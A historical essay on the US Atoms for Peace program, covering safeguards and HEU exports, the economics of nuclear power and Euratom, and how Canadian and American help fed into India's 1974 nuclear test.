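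The United States prepared for the Geneva conference of August 1955 by declassifying a large body of research. It also flew a small working reactor from its Oak Ridge laboratory to Geneva, displayed it there, and later sold it to Switzerland. The published papers covered reactor design, basic nuclear data and the chemistry of reprocessing, including methods for separating plutonium from used fuel. Governments kept enrichment technology secret, so after 1955 a country that wanted bomb material could find much more published help with plutonium than with highly enriched uranium.

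The release probably saved newcomers some years of laboratory work, but it was not the only source of the knowledge, since French chemists had already separated plutonium in 1949. Newcomers still needed a shielded plant and people with the experience to run it. The AEC kept declassifying material, and by the early 1970s virtually all the government's technical information on peaceful uses was open to any country. American officials were then surprised that allies wanted payment for their own information.

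Krige's argument that scientific exchange was also a way to gather intelligence applies to the countries receiving American help as well as to the Soviet scientists at Geneva. A government that sends its engineers to Argonne, invites American advisers and publishes its results also reveals how much it can do. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American scientists had visited the Israeli laboratory at Nahal Soreq and seen its work. But such visits covered only the site where the cooperation took place. Kratzer told the same hearing that Israel had a second reactor, a test reactor of about 20 megawatts in the Negev desert. The agreement did not cover that reactor and gave American inspectors no rights there.

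### The conditions and how officials enforced them

The early research agreements gave the United States only the right to observe reactors and fuel "from time to time". AEC officials thought this was enough because the fuel was low in enrichment and supplied in small amounts. From 1956, the broader agreements gave inspectors access at any time to all the places and data they needed to account for the material. Washington could also approve plant designs, require records, and decide where the recipient reprocessed its fuel. The controls followed the material, so they applied to plutonium made from American uranium and to anything made with that plutonium.

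The agreements let a country keep plutonium that it used for peaceful purposes under inspection, and the United States could claim only the surplus. This mattered little while most recipients had research reactors, but it would matter once they had power stations.

In 1965 the AEC described a typical inspection to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The American embassy notified the host government about three weeks before the visit. The inspectors compared the country's records with the AEC's, counted the fresh fuel elements, checked serial numbers, and used a portable gamma-ray detector to confirm that some of the elements contained enriched uranium. They counted the used elements in the storage pool and looked for the blue glow that radioactive fuel gives off in water. They usually could not measure the fuel in a running core, so they compared the reactor's power and control settings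 with earlier readings. The last check took place after the used fuel reached the United States or an approved plant elsewhere, where chemists could measure what was left.

The number of inspections depended on the size of the reactor, with up to six a year at 100 megawatts. The AEC's rule was that no more than 200 grams of fissile material, one-fortieth of a significant quantity of plutonium, should be able to disappear between two visits. The rule was strict on paper, but the AEC acknowledged that a government determined to cheat could keep false records.

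West German officials and industrialists had disputed the terms with Washington for years, and *The nuclear nation and the German question* argues that the tight control undercut the American claim that reactors were purely instruments of peace. Indonesia accepted inspection more readily, but its case showed how much the return of fuel depended on diplomacy. In January 1965 an inspector accounted for all of the country's American uranium-235, about 3 kilograms, but by April relations were so bad that Gore asked whether the United States could get it back. Seaborg replied that "the highest councils in Government" were studying the matter.

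The AEC's most effective way to apply pressure was through the renewal of agreements, because a reactor without one would eventually run out of fuel. It gave Israel only short extensions until Israel agreed to IAEA inspection in 1965, then extended the agreement for ten years. Congress sometimes pushed harder than the executive. In 1963 the AEC and the State Department seemed willing to help build a large power station at Tarapur in India on a promise of "sympathetic consideration" for IAEA inspection later. A congressional committee refused to support the project until India accepted international inspection, which it did.

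By April 1965 the AEC had handed over inspection in 12 countries to the IAEA, which had visited about 20 facilities in 11 countries. The IAEA sent its findings to its own staff and, as needed, to its Board of Governors, but gave the United States no full report. American officials had pressed hard for this system even though it gave them less information, which suggests that the agreements were not mainly a source of intelligence.

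Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, said nobody knew of any problems with the inspections so far. He added that nearly all the inspections had involved research reactors or very small ones, and that "the real test of the whole system" would come with large power plants in the next four or five years.

### From 20% fuel to weapon-grade fuel

The AEC's early limit of 20% enrichment was a safeguard, but it did not last. Researchers wanted small, powerful cores because neutron flux rises with a reactor's power and falls with the mass of uranium-235 in its core. The fuels of the time typically held only 0.5 to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so higher enrichment helped fit enough uranium-235 into a small core. At one gram of uranium per cubic centimetre, fuel enriched to 20% contains 0.2 grams of uranium-235, while fuel enriched to 93% contains 0.93 grams. Higher enrichment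 also let operators leave the fuel in the reactor longer.

Denser low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel would have worked as well as highly enriched uranium (HEU) in many reactors, but nobody had developed it. The weapons program was producing huge quantities of HEU, and Glaser and von Hippel's *Global Cleanout* explains that the superpowers relaxed their export rules to satisfy users who wanted performance and long-lived fuel. Some operators later said they had never considered any fuel but HEU.

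Around 1963 the AEC made the last increase in its export limit, from 90% to 93%, at the request of manufacturers. American research reactors used 93% fuel at home, so the manufacturers had been forced to keep two nearly identical materials apart. In 1965 a congressman asked Kratzer whether South Korea's reactor used 20% fuel because of the uneasy truce on the peninsula. Kratzer said the reactor's design was the only reason, and that the AEC was "perfectly prepared" to supply 90% fuel because inspection gave the agency all the assurance it needed.

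US exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) peaked in 1967 at more than 2,500 kilograms. The US Department of Energy counts 25.6 tonnes exported for peaceful use between 1957 and 1996, containing 18.6 tonnes of uranium-235, which is more than 700 significant quantities. Von Hippel gives a similar total of 26 tonnes for 1957 to 1992.

Sources differ on how many countries received American highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most of it went to Canada, Japan and the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. The US Department of Energy names 17 other recipients, from Argentina to Turkey, for a total of about 30. But von Hippel cites a Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate that 17.5 tonnes remained abroad in January 1993, spread over 51 countries. Tonnes of HEU moved from France and Germany to other countries and back, which may explain part of the difference.

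### Conversion and return

India's 1974 nuclear test drew attention to this material, and in 1978 the Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors program. Argonne, which had trained foreign reactor engineers in the 1950s, now had to find safer fuel for their reactors. By about 1990 its engineers had a uranium-silicon fuel with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, dense enough to convert most US-supplied reactors.

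The later obstacles were as much political as technical. The Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency each tried to get the other to pay, and work on denser fuels stopped for several years. Operators saw little reason to give up performance, especially if their competitors kept using highly enriched uranium (HEU). In 1992 Congress passed the Schumer amendment, which allowed HEU exports only to reactors whose operators promised to switch to low-enriched fuel as soon as a suitable one existed. The United States exported no HEU in 1995 or 1996.

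Used fuel piled up abroad because the United States' offer to take back highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel lapsed in 1988. The United States renewed the offer in 1996 for 5.2 tonnes of HEU in 33 countries. The renewed offer excluded another 12.3 tonnes, most of it originally sent to France and Germany.

By the end of 2005, engineers had converted 41 reactors that together had once needed about 250 kilograms of fresh bomb-grade uranium a year, according to Glaser and von Hippel (2006) in *Thwarting Nuclear Terrorism*. Only about one tonne of American highly enriched uranium had come back under the 1996 offer, and about ten tonnes were still overseas. These returns alone cannot explain the fall from 17.5 tonnes in 1993. European plants had probably reprocessed and diluted some of the material, and part of the difference may come from a different way of counting.

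By the early 2020s the US National Nuclear Security Administration counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that had switched to LEU or closed, and more than 30 countries that had got rid of all their HEU. These totals cover both American and Soviet supplies, so they do not show how much of the ten tonnes is still abroad. A few high-power reactors in Western Europe, including BR2 in Belgium and the neutron source in Grenoble, were still running on HEU because engineers had not yet qualified an LEU fuel dense enough for their compact cores.

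## The promise of cheap nuclear power and how it fared

Most recipients wanted nuclear technology for electricity, which research reactors do not produce. The best-known promise of nuclear power came from Strauss, the AEC's chairman, who told a gathering of science writers in September 1954 that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted fast and safe travel, much longer lives, and an end to great famines.

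Government planners did not expect nuclear power to be too cheap to charge for any time soon. Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, quotes an official judgment from the same period that American power reactors were "unlikely to produce economically competitive atomic power for a decade or more". Competitive meant only as cheap as power from coal.

### What Strauss meant

Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss was thinking of fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made the fullest case in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. It pointed out that the AEC's fusion program was still secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have named it.

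Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no support in Strauss's papers for the claim that he meant fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech all concerned current work on fission and isotopes. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion program in August 1955, he called fusion a very long-range prospect. The radio interview seems to settle the question, because Strauss was asked directly about fission. But Wellock also notes that Strauss had told the science writers he was speaking for himself, since a serious government body should not make predictions.

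The power companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. His objection explains much of what happened later. Uranium is cheap for the energy it yields, but a reactor is expensive to build, and its owner has to repay the construction cost however cheap the fuel is:

cost per kilowatt-hour ≈ (construction cost per kilowatt × yearly charge) ÷ hours run per year + fuel and staff

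An American plan of 1958 for Western Europe put the cost of building a nuclear plant at $350 per kilowatt. If interest and repayment come to 10% a year and the plant runs for 7,000 hours a year, construction alone adds 0.5 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A forecast from the 1950s at The National Archives in London gave the full cost of power from a new coal plant as 0.7 cents. It predicted that nuclear plants could match that, and would become cheaper than coal as scarcer miners and worse seams pushed the cost of coal power to about 1 cent. If the reactor cost twice as much to build, construction alone would add 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and eliminate that advantage.

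### "A cruel deception"

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower and his advisers privately debating the promise of cheap atomic power on 10 February. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, said it was "a cruel deception" to offer it to countries that lacked the technology to use it. Eisenhower disagreed, saying that a country could train its staff while the plant was being built, and that a reactor too expensive for the United States might be economical in the Andes. Dulles feared the diplomatic damage if, after more than a year of speeches, the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff".

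When Defense Secretary Charles Wilson kept returning to the cost, Eisenhower replied impatiently that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal. A ton of coal generates about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so at that price the fuel alone would have cost 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and almost any reactor could have competed. But $62 was probably what households paid, and power stations paid much less.

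Eisenhower also wanted to move quickly with Turkey, which he described as a strong ally in great need of power. Turkey received only a research reactor, which generated no electricity. Construction of the country's first nuclear power station began in 2018, with a Russian supplier.

Officials soon worried that they had oversold nuclear power. An Operations Coordinating Board paper, posted online by the rights group ICAAD, warned that the world's expectations of early nuclear power were higher than the technology and costs justified. If the United States did not explain the difficulties, other countries might accuse it of deliberately withholding a great benefit. A progress report covering the months to February 1957, also posted by ICAAD, said it would take time for developing countries to see material benefits, "particularly the production of electric power".

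One response was to build first where electricity was expensive, as Robert McKinney, a newspaper publisher who had chaired a citizens' panel for Congress, proposed in a May 1956 speech, *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy As an Instrument in International Relations*. Strauss opposed a crash program at home. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said that June, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*. In 1958, four years after Strauss's speech, the AEC aimed for competitive nuclear power in friendly foreign countries within five years and in the United States within ten, according to a report in the State Department's published records.

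### What poorer countries received

According to *The Wretched Atom* (Hamblin, 2021), the United States promised the developing world cures for disease, new foods, blooming deserts and abundant energy. Some promoters also wanted to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives.

By the end of 1974, India, Pakistan and Argentina were the only developing countries outside the Soviet bloc with a power reactor. Of the three, only India had bought one from an American supplier, for its station at Tarapur. Cost and small grids were both obstacles. Engineers usually advise that no single unit should exceed about a tenth of a country's generating capacity, so that the grid can survive its sudden loss. A country with 1,000 megawatts could therefore use a reactor of up to about 100 megawatts, but manufacturers were building ever larger ones to spread the construction cost over more electricity.

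Nuclear energy was rarely used for desalination. American and Israeli officials spent years in the 1960s studying a large plant that was never built. The main working example was a Soviet reactor at Aktau, on the Caspian Sea, which supplied up to about 80,000 cubic metres of fresh water a day from the 1970s to 1999. The world's desalination plants now produce more than a thousand times as much, nearly all of it without nuclear energy.

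Food irradiation, which kills insects and microbes and slows sprouting, became legal in dozens of countries but remained little used. *Status of Food Irradiation in the World* (Kume et al., 2009) estimated that about 405,000 tonnes of food were irradiated in 2005, a year when the world harvested around two billion tonnes of cereals alone.

Medical isotopes were the clearest success. Doctors use technetium-99m in some 30 to 40 million scans a year, and a handful of research reactors supply its parent isotope, molybdenum-99. One of the main producers is South Africa's SAFARI-1, which the United States supplied under Atoms for Peace and which started up in 1965. Patients in rich countries receive most of these scans. In 2022 the IAEA still counted more than 20 African countries with no radiotherapy.

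### Whose needs the offers served

The historian Hamblin argues that the promise of civilian atomic energy was above all a tool of state power. According to a review of his book in E-International Relations, he argues that American officials in the 1940s encouraged India, Brazil and Argentina to take up atomic farming and medicine, which needed only radioisotopes, a by-product of the weapons program. This kept those countries from competing for uranium and for monazite, a mineral that contains thorium. In his account, the same promises later distracted attention from the lack of progress on disarmament. Irwin (2023), in another review of the book, also stresses that American officials promoted civilian technology to countries that held uranium and other raw materials.

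Hamblin writes in an essay about his book *The Wretched Atom* (Rorotoko, 2023) that most governments wanted power plants. Critics saw a colonial pattern in which "white" atomic energy was for electricity and "colored" atomic energy was for farming and medicine. Japan was one country that looked beyond the United States. The newspaper owner Matsutarō Shōriki had helped the Americans promote atomic energy there, but when he realised in 1957 that no American power plant was coming, he and the Japanese government turned to Britain.

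American documents support much of this. The export policy of March 1955 listed access to foreign uranium and competition with Moscow among its aims. Hamblin's complaint about electricity is harder to accept as it stands. Cutler wanted to delay the plants because he thought they would be uneconomical, and Eisenhower overrode his doubts. If Cutler was right about the cost, a poor country that accepted isotopes instead of a reactor may have saved money. But the choice belonged to that country, and much of the advice it got came from agencies that wanted atomic energy to succeed.

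Mutation breeding is the best test of that last point. Breeders expose seeds or plants to radiation, grow large numbers of them and keep the few with useful mutations. In *Quickening nature's pulse*, Hamblin (2015) reports what specialists told the IAEA around 1960. A Cambridge plant breeder, G. D. H. Bell, saw no good evidence that the method made economic sense. Harold Smith of Brookhaven had "grave doubts" about its use in poorer countries, and the Californian soil scientist Perry Stout recommended studying fertiliser instead. The IAEA promoted it regardless. In India, the plant scientist M. S. Swaminathan claimed to have raised the protein content of wheat with radiation, a result that Hamblin calls exaggerated at best. Ronald Silow, a plant breeder at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), alleged that the IAEA's appetite for success stories led to false claims, as Hamblin (2013)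 recounts in *Want to speed up the pulse of nature?*

But the method did produce useful crops. In proto.life's *A short history of atomic gardening* (2021), the breeder Pathirana says it worked in countries whose governments bred crops centrally and distributed the seed. Pakistan's nuclear farm institute released the cotton variety NIAB-78 in 1983, and it became one of the country's leading varieties within a few years. The joint FAO and IAEA database of mutant varieties has more than 3,450 records, according to Zorrilla in *Mutant Variety Database for Climate-Smart Crops Enhanced With New Tools and Features*. The IAEA says it trains about 150 people a year in the technique.

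The number of varieties does not show how much land farmers plant with them, and the database includes garden plants. X-ray machines can also cause the mutations. According to Hamblin, scientists and the US Department of Agriculture found no significant difference between the effects of X-rays and atomic sources on plants. The gains were real, but breeders could have achieved many of them without a nuclear program.

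### The Euratom program

The largest American attempt to deliver cheap nuclear power was in Western Europe. The Suez crisis of 1956 had made oil supplies look insecure, and in 1957 three advisers urged Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany to build 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1967. The six countries set up Euratom at the start of 1958.

The American program was to provide the first 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963, though two of the reactors could take up to two years longer. The partners expected the plants to cost no more than $350 million without fuel, of which Washington would lend up to $135 million. Congress also authorised $90 million in guarantees in case the fuel cost more or wore out sooner than the manufacturers promised. It approved the sale or lease of 30 tonnes of uranium-235 as well. Euratom inspected its own plants, and the AEC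 could buy back up to 4.1 tonnes of plutonium for peaceful use, more than 500 significant quantities.

The first call for proposals produced a single plant, in Italy, and the whole program produced three.

| Plant | Country | Capacity | First power to the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garigliano | Italy | 150 MW | 1964 |
| Gundremmingen A | West Germany | 237 MW | 1966 |
| Chooz A | France, with Belgium | 305 MW after later upgrades | 1967 |

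Together they reached about 690 megawatts, or 69% of the goal. Only Garigliano met even the extended deadline. The World Bank lent $40 million for that plant, about $270 per kilowatt, which covered only part of the cost.

Europe's energy shortage had disappeared before the program got going. The Euratom countries had a coal surplus by mid-1959, according to a report to the National Security Council in the State Department's records, and oil was getting cheaper. France preferred its own natural-uranium reactors, which also made plutonium for its bombs. Two of the three plants had shut down for good by 1978. But the plants gave European companies experience with reactors that use ordinary water and LEU, the type France adopted around 1970 for the program that now supplies about two thirds of its electricity.

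### Reach and cost since then

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Reactors generated more in 2024 than in 1996, but total electricity production had more than doubled. In 2025, 31 countries had operating power reactors. Africa's only nuclear power station was in South Africa, and Latin America had seven reactors, in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

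In most industries, costs fall as builders gain experience. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that reactor construction costs in France rose instead, even though a single utility built standard designs in long series. Later figures from the French state auditors showed a smaller rise. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covered 349 reactors in seven countries. It found that costs rose steeply in the United States from the late 1960s, rose less in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

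Their figures are overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in a single night. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in 2017 that this hides the cost of slow construction, and that the Korean data had not been independently audited. The rise in American costs is not in dispute. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and site supervision.

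The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of about $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. Adjusted for inflation, the Euratom plan's $350 per kilowatt would be about $3,700, though interest accounts for part of the difference.

South Korea has come closest to what Eisenhower promised. It started with a small American research reactor, bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and now gets almost a third of its electricity from nuclear plants. It has also built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, the last of which opened in 2024.

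## India: from a Canadian research reactor to the 1974 test

India had an atomic program several years before Eisenhower offered to share the technology. Homi Bhabha, a physicist who had made his name at Cambridge in the 1930s, founded a research institute in Bombay in 1945 with money from the Tata industrial family. In 1948 the legislature of newly independent India passed an Atomic Energy Act that made the work secret, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru put Bhabha in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. When a legislator asked why the secrecy could not be limited to military research, Nehru answered that he did not know how to distinguish military research from peaceful research. He wanted atomic energy for peaceful uses, but he added that no pious sentiment would stop the nation if circumstances forced it to use the atom in other ways.

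India had little known uranium but a lot of thorium, in the monazite sands of its southern coast. Britain and the United States wanted access to these minerals, while India wanted to process them at home. Neither country would provide the technology, as Jayita Sarkar's working paper *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* explains, and in 1951 Bhabha's commission signed a research agreement with its French counterpart that treated the two as equal partners. By April 1954, according to a telegram published by the State Department (1954), the United States planned to buy 230 long tons of thorium nitrate from India for $1,133,440.

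Indian officials approached Washington within weeks of Eisenhower's speech. One proposed a joint enterprise to develop India's uranium, but Washington declined, Lavoy writes in his Arms Control Association retrospective. Bhabha asked an American diplomat for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions and for a joint station to collect airborne debris from them. Washington was "emphatically not interested", but according to Lavoy, American officials never suspected that Bhabha wanted a bomb. The request is weak evidence by itself that he did, because Nehru soon began to campaign against nuclear tests, and his government published a book on their effects in 1956.

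### Cirus and its heavy water

Bhabha's engineers built their first reactor, Apsara, at Trombay, near Bombay, and started it up in August 1956. It was a small pool reactor like Turkey's, and Britain supplied the enriched fuel. Bhabha had already arranged for a much larger reactor. In 1955 Canada had offered India a copy of the NRX, the research reactor at its Chalk River laboratory, as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme. The two governments signed the agreement on 28 April 1956. Under its terms, summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing the reactor and provided training. India contributed the site, the facilities, the labour and local materials.

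The new reactor, Cirus, had a heat output of 40 megawatts, eight times that of the American reactor at Nahal Soreq. It ran on natural uranium, so it produced large amounts of plutonium. *Exporting Disaster* (Martin, 1996), a report for a Canadian campaign against nuclear power, calls Cirus a "plutonium production reactor" and says Canada built the NRX to supply the American weapons program. Canada did sell NRX plutonium to the United States, but scientists also used the NRX for physics and for making isotopes, and India could use Cirus, a copy of the NRX, for any of these purposes.

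The United States supplied the heavy water that slowed the neutrons in Cirus, but accounts differ on how much. Lavoy reports a sale of 10 tons in February 1955, while a blog post, *India diverted fuel from a Canadian research reactor* (2019), gives 18.9 metric tons. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), posted by ICAAD, explain the difference. By June 1956 the commissioners had approved 11 short tons in addition to the 10 they had already authorised. The total of 21 short tons, or 19.05 metric tons, is within 1% of the blog's figure. At the agreed price of $28 a pound, India paid about $1.18 million, nearly as much as Washington was paying for its thorium nitrate. The AEC's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) dates the sale to 1960, which may be when the water arrived, since Cirus started up that year.

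The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says Canada and the United States each supplied half of the reactor's first uranium fuel. The claim about the American half is probably wrong, since a Canadian letter of February 1960 mentions only Canadian and Indian fuel elements.

### What "peaceful purposes" covered

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products, including the plutonium, only for peaceful purposes. It promised the United States that it would use the heavy water to research and use atomic energy "for peaceful purposes", and would keep the water under Indian jurisdiction. Read literally, the pledge to the United States covered only the water. Neither contract defined "peaceful", mentioned explosives or gave anyone the right to inspect.

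Canada later tried to add some checks, with little success. In February 1960 its high commissioner in New Delhi sent Nehru a letter on the subject. That April, Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington showed the letter to an American official but did not let him keep a copy. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960) records its terms. India's own commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the fuel elements that Canada supplied, up to 100 of them, although the letter acknowledged that nobody could tell this plutonium apart from what the Indian elements produced. Canada also got a first option to buy any plutonium India did not want.

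The American told Williamson he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson largely agreed, off the record. He said that the head of Canada's state reactor company had negotiated with Bhabha before the Canadian foreign ministry knew of it, and that Bhabha had even wanted to keep the arrangement from his own government. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was too deeply involved to insist. Three days later Williamson returned with a more diplomatic explanation. He said the 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, so Canada could not impose them afterwards. If the talks had failed, India would have finished the reactor alone and run it on Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that it would then break down and embarrass them.

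Washington had been just as lax with the heavy water, though it was strict about power reactors. In May 1955, three months after the first heavy water sale, Bhabha turned down a standard American research reactor and asked instead for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "onerous" and "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". American officials refused to consider it unless India accepted international inspection. Rabi, who chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, gave his warning about India that September, but the AEC still approved the second batch of heavy water without any right to inspect the reactor.

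India set out its objections to inspection in a note of April 1960, which reached the State Department (1960) through the embassy in New Delhi. It mainly objected that the IAEA's system would apply only to countries that asked for help, while the great powers, which had the bombs, would remain free of controls. India argued that safeguards on reactors, other equipment and natural uranium were redundant because all of these were freely available. It would accept safeguards only on fissile material supplied from abroad. It also argued that cost would not stop a country that could make its own fissile material and was determined to have a bomb.

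The complaint about discrimination was fair, but India's proposed rule would have left inspectors with nothing to check at Cirus. The reactor used imported equipment, heavy water and natural uranium, and the plutonium it made was Indian. A government could therefore have followed the rule fully and still used foreign help to stockpile bomb material.

### The reprocessing plant at Trombay

In 1958 Nehru approved a plant at Trombay, codenamed Phoenix, to separate the plutonium. It used the Purex process, in which an organic solvent draws uranium and plutonium out of dissolved fuel. American scientists had presented the chemistry at Geneva in 1955. Homi Sethna, a chemical engineer, led the project, and an American firm, Vitro International, helped with the plans. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2006) notes that Indian scientists also studied at American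 nuclear laboratories. By one widely cited count, more than 1,100 did so between 1955 and 1974. Canada trained others at Chalk River.

American officials thought a country could accomplish a lot using only the open literature. In an Atoms for Peace-era memorandum published by the National Security Archive, one official estimated that any reasonably advanced industrial country could build a plant separating 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for about half a million dollars. The Trombay plant cost roughly $7.5 million, about fifteen times as much, and handled perhaps half as much plutonium.

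In May 1964, as the plant was starting up, the State Department's intelligence chief could find no civilian need for it (Hughes, 1964, *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*). India could buy the small amounts of plutonium it needed for research cheaply, its first power station would use American fuel that would probably go back to America for reprocessing, and reactors that burned plutonium were years away. Hughes also mentioned an intelligence report that the operators of Cirus were replacing its core every six months, unusually often for a research reactor and suited to making weapon-grade plutonium. But he had seen no sign of weapons research, and concluded that India had probably taken only the first step toward a weapon, having uninspected plutonium available on demand.

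Bhabha did have a civilian explanation. In 1954 he had proposed to run natural-uranium reactors first, use their plutonium to start fast reactors, and eventually turn India's thorium into fuel. The plan required reprocessing, though not for many years. R. K. Nehru, a senior Indian diplomat, was more candid. *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, a report from the Australian envoy in Delhi, records him saying that the plant had some industrial uses but mattered mainly because it could be used for military manufacture if needed. He took Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's approval of the plant as evidence that the prime minister had never ruled out nuclear weapons for good.

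### How fast Cirus could make a bomb's worth

If Cirus averaged 70% of its 40-megawatt maximum output over a year, it would release 40 × 365 × 0.7 = 10,220 megawatt-days of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the rule of thumb for natural-uranium reactors, it would produce 9.2 kilograms of plutonium. Most accounts put the plutonium in India's test device at about 6 kilograms, less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

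| Share of full output over the year | Plutonium a year | Time for 6 kg | Time for 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.9 kg | 18 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6.6 kg | 11 months | 15 months |
| 70% | 9.2 kg | 8 months | 10 months |
| 82% (300 full days) | 10.8 kg | 7 months | 9 months |

The used fuel had to cool for some months before chemists could dissolve it. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports a Canadian estimate of up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. That figure assumes the reactor runs very well all year, and Cirus did not reach full power until 1963.

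The same arithmetic supports the report about six-month cores. At full power, Cirus would release about 7,200 megawatt-days in six months from a core of roughly 10 tonnes of uranium, or about 700 megawatt-days per tonne. A Canadian-designed power station normally leaves its fuel in about ten times as long, which makes its plutonium less suitable for bombs.

Soon after the test, Canadian officials guessed that India had between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium from Cirus alone, according to a cable to the State Department (1974) from its embassy in Ottawa. One of them privately thought the upper figure was closer to the truth. To produce that much, Cirus would have had to average between 36% and 72% of full output from 1963 onward, so both figures are possible. In January 1972, American intelligence had estimated that India had the capability for 20 to 30 weapons, which seems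 too high. At 6 kilograms each, that many weapons would have required 120 to 180 kilograms, and Cirus could not have made more than about 110 by then even if it had never shut down.

### Tarapur, where India accepted inspection

While India was building Trombay, Bhabha was trying to buy a power station. India invited bids for a plant of about 300 megawatts and refused safeguards, so a supplier willing to waive them would have had an advantage. According to a Foreign Office file, *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), British ministers decided to insist on safeguards and told Washington, Ottawa and their own manufacturers. They asked France to do the same, but the French replied that it was unreasonable to expect them to take on the obligations of the nuclear club without its privileges. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that British officials also discussed with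 the Americans whether to let firms bid without safeguards in cases like India's, where large political and economic interests were involved.

General Electric won the contract for two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and India accepted international inspection after the congressional committee insisted on it. The 1963 agreement was largely consistent with India's 1960 position, because the station would run only on enriched uranium from the United States and India had always been willing to accept controls on fissile material from abroad. *India now planning to become nuclear power*, a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, put the cost at $100 million and warned that the reactor could be used to make weapons. It gave an expected opening date of mid-1967, but commercial operation began only in 1969.

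The United States gave India more than $93 million in loans and grants under Atoms for Peace between 1954 and 1974, but dollar totals are a poor guide to what American aid did for the Indian bomb. About $70 million went to Tarapur, whose inspected reactors made no known contribution to the test. The test did depend on the heavy water for Cirus, which was supplied through a commercial sale worth little more than a million dollars.

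### Warnings before the test

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Bhabha argued publicly that bombs were cheap. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru as prime minister, allowed Bhabha to begin theoretical work on an underground explosion for peaceful purposes. Bhabha died in an air crash in January 1966, and his successor, Vikram Sarabhai, was less keen, but a group at Trombay under the physicist Raja Ramanna continued the work.

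Historians disagree about how far security drove this work. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), puts more weight on prestige, domestic politics and the ambitions of the scientists, who he says worked without a national security strategy in the late 1960s. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* challenges this with a note from about 1968 by P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who urged a reassessment of the national interest when Chinese tests were worrying Indian strategists. The note shows some strategic thinking near the top, but not that the scientists were following it.

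According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Canadian officials were "unsettled" in 1968 to learn that India might be developing a nuclear device. Indian officials insisted that they could use their technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. The claim was not outlandish, since the American and Soviet governments were promoting peaceful nuclear explosions themselves.

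In September 1970 the State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that using plutonium from American-assisted reactors in such devices would, in its view, breach the supply terms. On 16 November it gave the Indian government a formal note (aide-memoire) that named Cirus and the heavy water. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In October 1971 he wrote to Indira Gandhi that doing so would force Canada to reassess its nuclear cooperation. She replied that neither side could change its obligations unilaterally and that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case.

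The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects the intelligence of the next two years, much of it wrong. J. Lorne Gray, the Canadian reactor executive who had negotiated with Bhabha, said there was "no chance" of a test while Mrs Gandhi and Sethna, by then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, were in office. He thought a device would take three or four years to prepare. Other Canadian officials estimated a year at most. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat correctly told the Americans that India had decided to test and would use the desert in Rajasthan, but the Americans discounted his opinion as unofficial. In August the American agencies put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Their review two years later judged that 60 to 40 in favour would have been right. Perkovich conjectures that Mrs Gandhi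 approved the final preparations in September 1972.

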